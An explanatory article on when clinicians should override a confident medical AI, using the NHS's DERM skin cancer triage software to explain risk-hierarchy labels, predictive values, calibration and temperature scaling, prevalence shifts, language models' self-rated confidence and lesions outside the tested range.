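# When clinicians should override a confident medical AI, with skin cancer triage as the example

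## How AI triage of suspected skin cancer works and where a clinician can intervene

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, including mammograms, retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of moles. The software usually returns a firm answer, and somebody has to decide whether to act on it. But for some patients with suspected skin cancer, some hospitals in England let the software's answer take effect without a clinician looking at it.

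Suppose a GP refers a 58-year-old woman to hospital with a mole on her calf. A healthcare assistant photographs the mole, and the software labels it "benign". The hospital could now discharge her by letter, but a dermatologist reviews the case first. The mole looks harmless enough in the photograph. The dermatologist is uneasy because the patient reports that it has darkened over three months and that her brother had melanoma. Should the dermatologist let the discharge go ahead, or overrule the label and have her seen?

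To *override* an AI output is to act against it, in either direction (the term in the NHS studies is "overturn"). An output is *confident* if it has a high score or, as in this case, is a flat label with no sign of doubt. Whether the dermatologist should override the label depends first on what it means, which is rather different from what most people would guess.

### From the GP's referral to the result

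The London company Skin Analytics makes the software, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). According to the company's announcement, 25 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) already use it, and all 18 trusts in the South East will start this autumn, as reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A GP refers the patient on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, and the hospital should then diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. More than 650,000 people entered this pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. About 6% of patients on the pathway turn out to have cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises the NHS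 on new treatments and devices. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) gives 6.5% for 2019/20. The case for triage by software is that the other 94% take up dermatologists' time, though most of them don't need it urgently.

The patient then has an imaging appointment. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how these appointments ran at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant recorded the patient's history and consent, then took three pictures with an iPhone. One showed where the lesion was, one was a close-up, and one was taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light that shows structures the naked eye misses. DERM analyses the dermoscopic picture.

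The same member of staff checks whether DERM may assess the lesion. Its intended use excludes patients under 18, open ulcers, lesions too large for the lens, lesions under hair, tattoos or scars, and anything on the palms, soles or genitals or under a nail. According to company data cited by NICE, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fail this check. Those patients stay on the pathway to a dermatologist. The images must also be good enough for DERM to use. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 208 of the first 1,230 lesions to go through DERM at a dermatology department in North West England had images the algorithm could not use. A dermatologist reviewed those lesions remotely instead.

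For a lesion that passes, DERM returns one of seven labels:

- melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma, the three main skin cancers;
- intra-epidermal carcinoma (also called Bowen's disease) or actinic keratosis, which are pre-cancerous;
- atypical naevus, an unusual-looking mole;
- benign, which lumps together several harmless conditions.

If the AI labels any lesion as something other than "benign", the case normally goes to an NHS dermatologist, who looks at the pictures and history on a screen and decides whether to discharge the patient, arrange follow-up or order a biopsy. Trusts can agree their own routes for lower-risk labels such as actinic keratosis. If the AI labels every lesion "benign", the patient can leave the urgent pathway with a letter and advice to watch the lesions and come back if any of them change.

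Hospitals differ in whether a clinician reviews the AI's benign result before it takes effect. Some require this review, called a *second read*. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics did it within 48 hours, using the patient's clinical information and smartphone pictures. The consultant could agree to the discharge or overturn it, and overturned cases went to a hospital dermatologist. Other hospitals have moved to *autonomous use*, in which the benign result takes effect for some patients without a clinician's review. *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, 2025) announced such a pathway in July 2025. NHS England advises trusts to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once they have "local confidence" in how they run the system, but it wants trusts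 to keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin.

So the uneasy dermatologist in the example works in a hospital that still has a second read. If the AI were used autonomously, the woman's letter would normally have gone out already.

### The label is the worst plausible diagnosis

DERM's labels follow a risk hierarchy. Each serious diagnosis has an *operating threshold*, the score above which the system flags the lesion, and the label is the most serious diagnosis whose score crosses its threshold. The label is therefore not always the most likely diagnosis, although a doctor would naturally read it that way. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a lesion that is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, but is labelled "melanoma" because it also crosses the melanoma threshold. Earnshaw and colleagues describe a hypothetical mole that could be labelled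 "melanoma" despite having a 95% chance of being benign and a 5% chance of being melanoma.

DERM deliberately reports the most serious plausible diagnosis. Each version has fixed thresholds, chosen to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas. As a result, the label seldom names the right disease. Among 318 lesions biopsied after a dermatologist had seen the patient in person, Earnshaw and colleagues found that DERM's label matched the laboratory diagnosis in 28.6%, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. Some of that gap may come from poor photographs, as they suggest, and lesions that a dermatologist chooses to biopsy are not a random sample. Still, a system designed this way would do badly on this measure even when it worked as intended. In Birmingham, the newer of two DERM versions labelled 540 lesions "melanoma", including all 58 melanomas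 in the group.

"Melanoma" therefore means that a score crossed a threshold the company deliberately set low. "Benign" is much more reassuring, because it means that none of the six other diagnoses crossed its threshold. The dermatologist sees only the label, not how close the lesion came to a threshold, so a mole just under the melanoma threshold and a mole far below it are both reported as "benign".

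### What happens to a thousand lesions

To estimate how often a "benign" result is wrong, suppose that DERM assesses 1,000 lesions and that 6% of them are cancer (the *prevalence*). *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for NICE, reports a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%, pooled from data that the company supplied.

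| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 58 | 325 | 383 |
| **Cleared** | 2 | 615 | 617 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the test flags, here 58 of 60. *Specificity* is the share of lesions without cancer that the test clears, here 615 of 940. Both are calculated down the columns, which group lesions by true diagnosis. The dermatologist doesn't know the true diagnosis, so to judge how far to trust the test's label, she needs the predictive values, which are calculated across the rows. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared lesions that are truly free of cancer, about 99.6% (calculated before rounding to whole lesions). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged lesions that are truly cancer, 58 of 383, or about 15%.

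The baseline for the 99.6% figure is 94%, the share of all lesions that are free of cancer. Marking every lesion "benign" would therefore be right 94% of the time, but it would miss all 60 cancers in every 1,000 lesions. Among the lesions that DERM clears, about 4 in every 1,000 are cancers. The baseline for melanoma alone is higher. Melanomas made up 2.2% of the Birmingham lesions that the newer version assessed, so calling none of them melanoma would be right nearly 98% of the time. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's claim of "ruling out melanoma with 99.96% accuracy" should be compared with a baseline of roughly that size.

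The predictive values also change with prevalence, even when the software stays the same. Among the lesions that the older version assessed in Birmingham and for which Thomas and colleagues had a final diagnosis, 16% were cancer. If prevalence in the table were 16% instead of 6%, the missed cancers would rise from 2 to 6, the negative predictive value would fall to 98.9%, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 35%. A "benign" result would therefore be less reliable at a hospital whose GPs refer more selectively. This may partly explain why Walton and colleagues also report trial data in which around 1% of people would go home with a malignant lesion under autonomous use, compared with 0.2% in the table. Most of these lesions would be basal cell carcinomas.

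Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, DERM would flag one or both of the 2 missed cancers, but also many of the 615 harmless lesions. A better model can reduce both types of error. In Birmingham, specificity for cancer rose from 45.0% with the older version to 64.8% with the newer one, and sensitivity rose from 96.0% to 98.9%, although the two versions assessed different patients.

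The table's accuracy figures seem to count only the three cancer labels as a flag, which is how Thomas and colleagues score "malignant or not", but in practice a pre-cancer label also leads to a dermatologist. DERM labelled two basal cell carcinomas in their study as Bowen's disease, so they count as misses under this scoring even though DERM referred both. For the same reason, DERM discharges fewer people than the 617 cleared lesions suggest. NHS England expects it to discharge around 30% of cases, and Walton and colleagues put the share at about half.

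### Rejecting "benign" and rejecting "suspicious"

If the dermatologist in the example rejects a benign label needlessly, the patient makes a trip to hospital, may have a biopsy, and takes an appointment that someone else was waiting for. If she accepts a benign label that is wrong, a cancer goes on growing until the patient or the GP notices. The harm from that delay depends on the type of cancer. Most of the malignant lesions in Walton's trial data were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, but melanoma causes about 90% of skin cancer deaths. Because missing a melanoma is so much worse than calling in a patient unnecessarily, a fairly modest suspicion of melanoma can justify an override. A vague misgiving isn't enough, though, because only about 2 of the 617 cleared lesions are cancers, and a dermatologist who overrode the AI on every such misgiving would call in hundreds of people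 to find them.

Rejecting a *suspicious* label is much more routine. Of the 383 flagged lesions, 325 are not cancer, and the pathway relies on dermatologists to recognise them. An obvious seborrhoeic keratosis labelled "melanoma" should not puzzle a dermatologist, since the risk hierarchy produces such labels. Accepting the label needlessly can also do harm, and some of the clinicians whose views NICE considered worried that DERM's over-labelling of low-risk lesions would lead to more biopsies. Most overrides in this direction will be correct. The wrong ones are worse than a needless recall, however, because they send home a patient whose cancer the software had flagged, and nobody else reviews the case before discharge. The dermatologist therefore needs a positive reason to think the lesion harmless, beyond knowing that DERM often raises false alarms.

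### One patient and a whole service

The hospital's decision about whether a dermatologist should check every mole the AI labels benign rests on different facts from the decision about whether to bring this woman in. It affects thousands of moles rather than one, and it depends on how many cancers the dermatologist would catch, how many harmless lesions they would send on by mistake, and what else they could do with the time.

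On the table's figures, a hospital needs about 260 second reads for each cancer that DERM has missed. According to NICE, Skin Analytics charges £17 for a read by its own dermatologist, so finding each missed cancer would cost roughly £4,500 even if the reader caught every one, not counting the unnecessary appointments. Skin Analytics, which has an obvious interest in the answer, estimates in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by using DERM autonomously. Those appointments matter because the country is short of dermatologists. A 2021 review counted 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacant posts.

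A hospital could reasonably drop the second read based on calculations like these, but that would not mean the dermatologist was wrong to worry about the darkening mole. The 99.6% is an average over every lesion that DERM clears, including many that would never have worried anyone, and she has particular reasons to think this one is not average. If the biopsy proved her right, that one cancer would not show that the hospital needs a second reader for every patient.

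Under autonomous use, the GP gets the patient back after a benign label and can still override it by referring her again. In practice, the patient can also challenge the label by seeking advice, as her letter tells her to do if the mole keeps changing.

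## What a high confidence score says about one patient

The 99.6% figure describes all the lesions that DERM clears as a group. The dermatologist would rather have a number for the mole in front of her. Suppose her software labelled the mole on the woman's calf "benign, 98%". She can take this to mean that 98 out of 100 such moles are harmless and 2 are cancers only if somebody has compared the software's scores with what patients turned out to have, and if those patients resembled the ones in her clinic.

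### From a photograph to a score

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings. Developers train a network by running labelled images through it and adjusting the settings to reduce its errors. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis, 2026) describes a fairly typical network for skin. It condenses the photograph into a list of numbers, adds the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, and calculates one raw number, the *logit*, for each of seven diagnoses. A higher logit counts in favour of that diagnosis.

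Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the *softmax* function, turns them into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. If the logits are 4 for benign, 1 for basal cell carcinoma and 0 for melanoma, the three results are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the scores are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If every logit were twice as large, the diagnoses would stay in the same order but the benign score would rise to 99.7%.

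Softmax turns any three numbers, even random ones, into positive scores that add up to 100%. Expressing the score as a percentage therefore doesn't show that 93.6% of such lesions are benign.

Training also tends to push scores towards 0 and 1. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct diagnosis, so the penalty is 0.105 when that score is 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. In theory, with unlimited data, this penalty is lowest when the scores match the true frequencies. But a large network can learn to classify almost all of its training images correctly, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that raising its confidence in those answers then lowers the penalty further. The network is then also nearly certain about new images, where it makes more mistakes. In one of their experiments, on photographs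 of everyday objects, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during one stage of training, but the penalty on the same images rose because the network's probabilities had become less accurate.

Melanomas are also scarce in the data used to train skin classifiers. Pathirana and colleagues compensated by showing the network rare diagnoses more often and penalising mistakes on them more heavily. This helps a network find rare cancers, but it also tends to inflate their scores relative to how common they are. Data augmentation, the routine use of altered copies of training images, can affect scores too. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) trained melanoma networks with and without it and found that it brought the scores closer to the true frequencies. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that "98%" means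 the same thing after a software update.

A score can be good for sorting lesions without being a probability. ADAE, the program that won an international melanoma competition in 2020, gives negative scores, and a score closer to zero means a more suspicious lesion. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues tested it on 603 lesions that dermatologists at a New York cancer centre had decided to biopsy (*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, 2023). With a threshold meant to catch 95% of melanomas, it caught 96.8%.

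### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it agrees with how often the predicted result proves true. For a cancer score, the formal condition is

P(cancer | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In words, among lesions with a score of 2%, 2% are cancers, and likewise for every other score. Guo and colleagues apply the same condition to whichever diagnosis the network chooses, so of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The two versions can differ, and the cancer version is the one that helps a dermatologist decide whether to send someone home.

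To be useful, a score must rank cancers above harmless lesions as well as being calibrated. A program that gave every patient on the urgent pathway a 6% risk would be calibrated, since about 6% of them have cancer, but it would be useless for triage. The standard measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in a calibrated program would make the stated risks too low without changing the AUROC.

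To check calibration, researchers sort lesions into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that proved to be cancer. A *reliability diagram* plots the average score along the bottom and the observed share up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The stated risk is too high for points below the diagonal and too low for points above it. The invented example below has 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers.

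| Average score | Lesions | Cancers | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 700 | 14 | 2% | 1 point |
| **10%** | 200 | 16 | 8% | 2 points |
| **60%** | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, ignoring their direction, and weights each by its share of the lesions:

ECE = (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 30) = 4.1 percentage points.

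That ECE would count as respectable, since Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10 points in most of the networks they tested before any correction. But it is an average, and the gap among the highest scores is 30 points. Worse, it barely reflects the error among the lowest scores. A hospital that discharged everyone in the lowest group would miss 14 cancers when the scores implied 7, but that discrepancy adds only 0.7 points to the ECE. For a decision about sending patients home, the low end of the reliability diagram is much more informative than the ECE.

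A low ECE is especially easy to achieve when a disease is rare. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used a test set from the 2020 competition in which 261 of 10,982 images showed melanoma. Software that gave every image in that set a 0% risk would miss every melanoma but still have an ECE of 2.4 points.

Caution about malignancy is reasonable, but it should be built into the operating threshold rather than the displayed probabilities. A hospital can flag every lesion with a risk above 2% and still display the true risk, whereas a clinician who sees an inflated 30% can't tell how much the risk has been overstated. Some developers nevertheless argue that errors in the cautious direction are harmless. *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* reports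 an ECE of about 15 points for a classifier that overstates the risk of malignancy, and still calls its probabilities "highly trustworthy for conservative clinical decision-making".

### Temperature scaling, and what it leaves broken

The usual fix is *temperature scaling*. Developers divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax step, and choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers the highest score, and one below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the benign score drops from 93.6% to 73.6%.

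Temperature scaling is crude but often works very well. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one large network from 16.5 to 1.3 points, and finding the best temperature takes less than a second. Pathirana and colleagues needed a temperature of 2.50 for their skin classifier because its original scores were far too confident. The correction reduced its ECE from 5.2 to 0.9 points.

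Some skin classifiers are under-confident instead. In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) tested six networks and found ECEs between 4.1 and 7.7 points before temperature scaling and between 2.7 and 3.8 afterwards. They describe the unscaled networks as over-confident, but all six fitted temperatures were below 1, which means that scaling made the scores more extreme and that the original scores were, on the whole, under-confident. The training method may be the reason, since it included techniques that discourage extreme scores, such as blending two images and their labels.

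Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, which changes the percentages but not the ranking of the diagnoses. If the network ranks "benign" first for a melanoma, it will still do so after scaling. In software with only two outcomes, cancer and no cancer, the ranking of patients by predicted risk also stays the same.

Temperature scaling can also leave individual diagnoses poorly calibrated. After scaling, the overall expected calibration error in the study by Pathirana and colleagues was 0.9 points, but the melanoma scores were still off by 4.4 points on average and the scores for ordinary moles by 5.7. Only 11% of the test images showed melanoma, so 4.4 points is a sizeable error. The overall figure covers only confidence in the top diagnosis for each image, and most of the images showed ordinary moles. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023)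 describes a variant that fits a separate temperature for each class, but there are few images of a rare cancer to fit it on.

Differences between groups of patients are harder to see. Suppose software gives each of 200 people a 10% risk of cancer. Half are under 50, and 5 of them have cancer. The other half are over 50, and 15 of them have cancer. The overall rate is 10%, as stated, so the reliability diagram looks perfect. But the stated risk is twice the true risk for the younger patients and two-thirds of the true risk for the older ones. A single temperature would move both groups' scores by the same amount, so it couldn't correct both.

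Something similar seems to happen with ADAE. Dominique and colleagues used a statistical test that looks for any group of patients whose outcomes differ from their predicted risks, and they found miscalibration in both datasets. Apart from the score itself, age was the characteristic most closely linked to the miscalibration. On the competition images, ADAE mostly overestimated the risk. The test counted any discrepancy, however small, so it doesn't show that the errors are large enough to change a decision. They found no strong link between miscalibration and skin type, but this is little reassurance for patients with dark skin, because the only dataset that recorded skin type had 22 lesions from people with type IV skin and none from people with types V or VI, the darkest on the six-point scale.

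Nor does a temperature that suits one hospital necessarily suit another. Pınar and colleagues trained their networks on images from Austria and Australia, then tested them on 15,172 images from Barcelona. Refitting the temperature on 961 Barcelona images improved the calibration of two networks and made it worse for two others. The networks' accuracy, averaged equally over the diagnoses, had meanwhile fallen by 25 percentage points, although their ECEs on the new images were only 3 to 6 points even before the refit. These two results are compatible. The networks were right on only a little over half of the Barcelona images, and an ECE that small means that their average confidence was also not far from half. (How to recognise the individual images that a model can't handle is a separate problem.)

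### The same score in a clinic with more cancer

Even a perfectly calibrated score is calibrated for a particular mix of patients. Suppose the woman's 2% cancer risk is accurate for a clinic where 6% of lesions are cancers, and a second clinic, where 20% are cancers, installs the same software. Correcting the risk for the second clinic is simplest in odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. A 2% risk is odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204.

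By Bayes' theorem, the odds of cancer after seeing a score are the product of two factors. One is how many times more common that score is among cancers than among harmless lesions. The other is the odds of cancer before seeing the score, which come from the prevalence. If only the prevalence differs between the clinics, the score can be converted by swapping the second factor:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

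The prevalence odds are 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.0638 in the first clinic and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the second. The new odds are 0.0204 × (0.25 ÷ 0.0638) = 0.0799, which is a risk of about 7.4%. The display still shows "benign, 98%", but in the second clinic it should show "benign, 92.6%".

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it pulls every score towards 50%. A temperature of about 1.54 would also turn 2% into 7.4%, but it would lower an 80% cancer risk to 71%. In a clinic with more cancer, that 80% should rise to 94%.

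Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of such shifts on 30 medical imaging tasks, none of them dermoscopic. Calibration worsened as the mix of diagnoses moved further from the mix in development, and temperature scaling wasn't enough to fix it. Adding an adjustment for the new prevalence kept calibration error close to zero and required only an estimate of that prevalence, not newly labelled images. Of 53 studies that used the same image collections, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating its model.

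The formula assumes that cancers look the same in both clinics, and that harmless lesions do too. Godau and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing different proportions of images from the same collections to create their new mixes, but real clinics may not meet the assumption. Dominique and colleagues found that, at thresholds that caught about 95% of melanomas, ADAE cleared 71% of the other lesions in the competition images but only 40% of those in the New York study. A change in prevalence cannot by itself change the share of melanomas caught or the share of other lesions cleared, so the lesions must have been different, probably because the New York dermatologists biopsied only moles that already looked worrying. Marchetti and colleagues report that when they restricted the competition images to lesions with a laboratory diagnosis, ADAE's AUROC was almost the same as in their own study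 (0.854 against 0.857).

The same thing could happen with GP referrals, and it matters how the GPs' selection raised the prevalence. If the GPs around the second clinic hold back lesions only because they look harmless in ways the photograph captures, a mole with a 2% score still has a 2% risk there, and the clinic sees fewer such moles. If the GPs select on things the photograph doesn't show, such as recent growth or a family history, the risk at every score goes up, and 7.4% is about right. GPs presumably do both, so the true figure for the second clinic probably lies between 2% and 7.4%. The hospital would need its own results to find out where.

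### When a language model rates its own confidence

Anyone can now give a general-purpose AI model a photograph of a rash or a mole and ask for a diagnosis and a confidence rating. The model generates the rating as text, like the rest of its answer, rather than as a softmax score over a fixed list of diseases.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested whether such ratings track agreement with dermatologists. The study gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview photos that members of the public had taken of their own skin conditions. Each model offered up to three diagnoses per case and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already reviewed every case, also giving up to three diagnoses each. The calibration test covered 318 cases and counted a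 model's diagnosis as agreeing if at least one of the three dermatologists had listed it.

That is a lenient standard, and the models still fell well short of it. When Gemini 3 Flash gave its top rating of 5, a dermatologist had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time. The rate was 47% for GPT-4o-mini and somewhere in between for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dolphin and Knowles treat a rating of 5 as a claim of 100%, which is debatable, since a person who ticks "5 out of 5" doesn't usually mean absolute certainty.

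However one reads the scale, the models' confidence in their first-choice diagnosis barely varied from case to case. It averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, and was almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence in the same case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). Higher ratings did go with higher agreement overall, but that calculation pooled first, second and third choices, so it may largely reflect that a model's first choice is usually better than its third. A clinician would learn very little from the rating about whether a particular case is difficult.

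The study compared the models with dermatologists' opinions about photographs, not with biopsies, so a model could agree with the dermatologists and share their mistake, or disagree and be correct. The dermatologists also often disagreed with one another. On a harder subset of 78 cases, Dolphin and Knowles found that each dermatologist's first choice matched the joint first choice of the other two only 29% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did equally well on that measure. The 67% and 47% figures are therefore rates of agreement with dermatologists rather than accuracy rates, and they don't measure cancer detection specifically, because the collection includes many rashes and infections. The three models were also low-priced or mid-priced, and their makers' strongest models might do better.

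### What to ask of a displayed score

Before relying on "benign, 98%", the dermatologist should find out what the 98% refers to. It might be the chance that the lesion is not cancer, the chance that the top diagnosis is correct, or only a softmax output that nobody has checked. Its meaning also depends on what the developers counted as the truth. In the image collection behind the classifiers of Pathirana and Pınar, little more than half of the cases were confirmed in a laboratory. The rest were labelled using follow-up, expert consensus or a specialised microscope. Where experts supply the labels, a single "correct" diagnosis can hide disagreement among them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) had to simulate nine dermatologists' opinions for each image, with average agreement of about 75%, because the public collection it used does not record how individual readers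 differed.

She should also ask which patients the developers used to measure calibration, and what share of them had cancer. Calibration may not carry over from patients whom specialists selected for biopsy to patients straight from a GP, or from one software version to the next. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, recommends that studies report calibration, predictive values at the observed prevalence, and the tool's intended users and patients. If a manufacturer can't supply this information, the score may still help her rank lesions by suspicion, but she shouldn't treat it as a percentage risk.

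Misreading a score can distort even an expert's judgement. Marchetti and colleagues asked dermatologists to estimate the risk of melanoma before and after seeing ADAE's score. The dermatologists ranked the lesions better after seeing it, and their AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.82. But their average estimate also rose, from 20% to 24%, when only 16% of the lesions were melanomas. Of the five dermatologists who contributed most of the lesions, three moved closer to the true average and two moved further away.

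Many devices, including DERM, show only a label, not a score for the individual patient. The dermatologist can then question only the label's predictive value, which she can adjust for a different prevalence with the same odds formula.

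## Recognising patients and images the model was not tested on

Correcting DERM's predictive value for a different prevalence makes sense only if researchers have tested DERM on that kind of lesion. If the woman's mole were on the sole of her foot instead of her calf, DERM's published accuracy figures wouldn't cover it. Her case would be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the patients and images that the developers trained and tested the model on. The software might still label the mole, and the label would look the same as any other.

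### Why an unfamiliar lesion can get a confident label

A classifier can assign only the diagnostic labels its developers gave it. DERM has seven, and none means "none of these". Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for version 5 warn that DERM does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. DERM can only give a photograph of one a label meant for something else.

In software that displays a score, the softmax step can hide the fact that a lesion is unfamiliar, because the score depends only on the gaps between the logits. Suppose a network gives a familiar mole logits of 6 for benign, 2 for basal cell carcinoma and 1 for melanoma, which produce a benign score of 97.6%. An unfamiliar lesion that resembles none of the three might get logits of −6, −10 and −11. The gaps are the same, so the benign score is again 97.6%.

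DERM doesn't display a score, but it has a similar weakness. A disease that crosses none of its six thresholds gets the most reassuring label, "benign", by default.

DERM has labelled rare cancers "benign", though not often. Thomas and colleagues count 19 rare cancers among the lesions it assessed in Birmingham and West Suffolk. DERM labelled 16 of them "melanoma" or "squamous cell carcinoma", which was the wrong diagnosis but sent the patients to a dermatologist. The older version of DERM labelled the other three "benign". Two were deposits of melanoma under the skin, with no change at the surface. The third was a marginal zone lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, which had changed the skin.

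When DERM misses a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert carry out a *root cause analysis*, going through the images, the history and the laboratory report to find out why. They concluded that the two melanoma deposits had not been suitable for the service. That seems right, since a photograph of normal skin can't show a tumour underneath it. But the conclusion helps the next patient only if the GP or the person taking the photograph notices that the lump is under the skin rather than in it. Thomas and colleagues report no such conclusion about the lymphoma, and none of DERM's exclusions would apply to a lymphoma that looks like an ordinary suspicious lesion.

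### Software that looks for unfamiliar images

Some developers add an *out-of-distribution detector*, which tries to recognise unfamiliar cases from the image itself. One common method uses the list of numbers into which the network condenses each photograph. The developers average these lists for each known diagnosis, and the detector measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average:

d(x) = min over k of ‖f(x) − μₖ‖

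Here f(x) is the list for the new image x, μₖ is the average list for diagnosis k, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. If d(x) is above a chosen limit, the image goes to a clinician.

Choosing the limit involves a trade-off similar to the one for DERM's thresholds. If 95% of familiar images lie within 5 units of an average, a limit of 5 would needlessly flag 50 of every 1,000 ordinary lesions and still pass an unfamiliar lesion 4 units away. Unfamiliar diseases can lie that close because the network learned only the features that separate its known diagnoses. If the feature that distinguishes a lymphoma from a harmless bump did not help with that task, the network may have discarded it.

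A photograph of a wall is presumably easy to recognise as unfamiliar, but a skin disease that is new to the model is harder. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, tested a skin classifier on images of diagnoses it had no label for. They found only limited separation between those images and familiar ones.

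Other methods measure the model's uncertainty, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared five such methods on about 5,900 skin images. Uncertainty was generally higher for lesions that more of the methods got wrong. But for the lesions that nearly every method got wrong, uncertainty dipped and overconfidence peaked. The test images all came from the same collections as the training images, so the methods could do worse on images from elsewhere.

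According to Skin Analytics, DERM checks that each picture shows skin and is of the expected type, then rejects pictures that are too dark or blurred before analysing the rest. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma would presumably pass these checks. DERM also does not use the patient's age, the site of the lesion or any report of change, even if the hospital's system records them. It therefore cannot detect from the records that a patient is 16 or that the lesion is on her palm, so staff have to apply the exclusions.

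### DERM's exclusions

| Exclusion | Why the result is unreliable |
|---|---|
| **Patient under 18** | DERM is for adults, and its trials recruited adults |
| **Open or ulcerated lesion** | Blood, crust or lost skin can hide the structures DERM analyses |
| **Lesion too large to photograph whole** | The most suspicious part may be outside the picture |
| **Lesion under hair, a tattoo or a scar** | The covering hides or alters the lesion's pattern |
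| **Lesion under a nail, in the eye, on a mucosal surface, or on a palm or sole** | The tissue has a different structure, and DERM lacks the data |
| **Lesion already biopsied** | The biopsy removed part of the lesion and may have left a scar |

A trial register entry on MedPath gives "different skin structure" as the reason for excluding palms, soles, nails and mucosal surfaces such as the lips. Thomas and colleagues say the developers would need more data to validate DERM on those sites. Most of the other reasons concern what a photograph can show. DERM is also unsuitable for rashes, infections and monitoring treatment.

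Some limits depend on the equipment and the hospital. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the lens could capture lesions up to 15 mm across. The hospital that Earnshaw and colleagues studied accepted lesions up to 23 mm, but excluded patients with four or more lesions.

The exclusions remove many patients. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of their characteristics, in line with about 25% in the company's NHS data. Dermatologists working from photographs can't assess everything either, but they can assess more than DERM. The company's economic model assumes 90% of people are eligible for remote review by a dermatologist and 81% for DERM.

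DERM's accuracy figures therefore cover only about three-quarters of the lesions on the pathway. Walton and colleagues warn that leaving out so many people may have biased the studies. The estimate that DERM could halve referrals to dermatologists also applies only to eligible lesions. If 25% of lesions are ineligible and DERM clears half of the rest, more than 60% of all lesions still go to a dermatologist.

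If DERM has labelled an excluded lesion by mistake, the clinician should disregard the label, however high the confidence score. DERM's studies can show how much a label should change the estimated risk for an eligible lesion, but they excluded moles on the sole, so they don't show what a label or score means for those moles.

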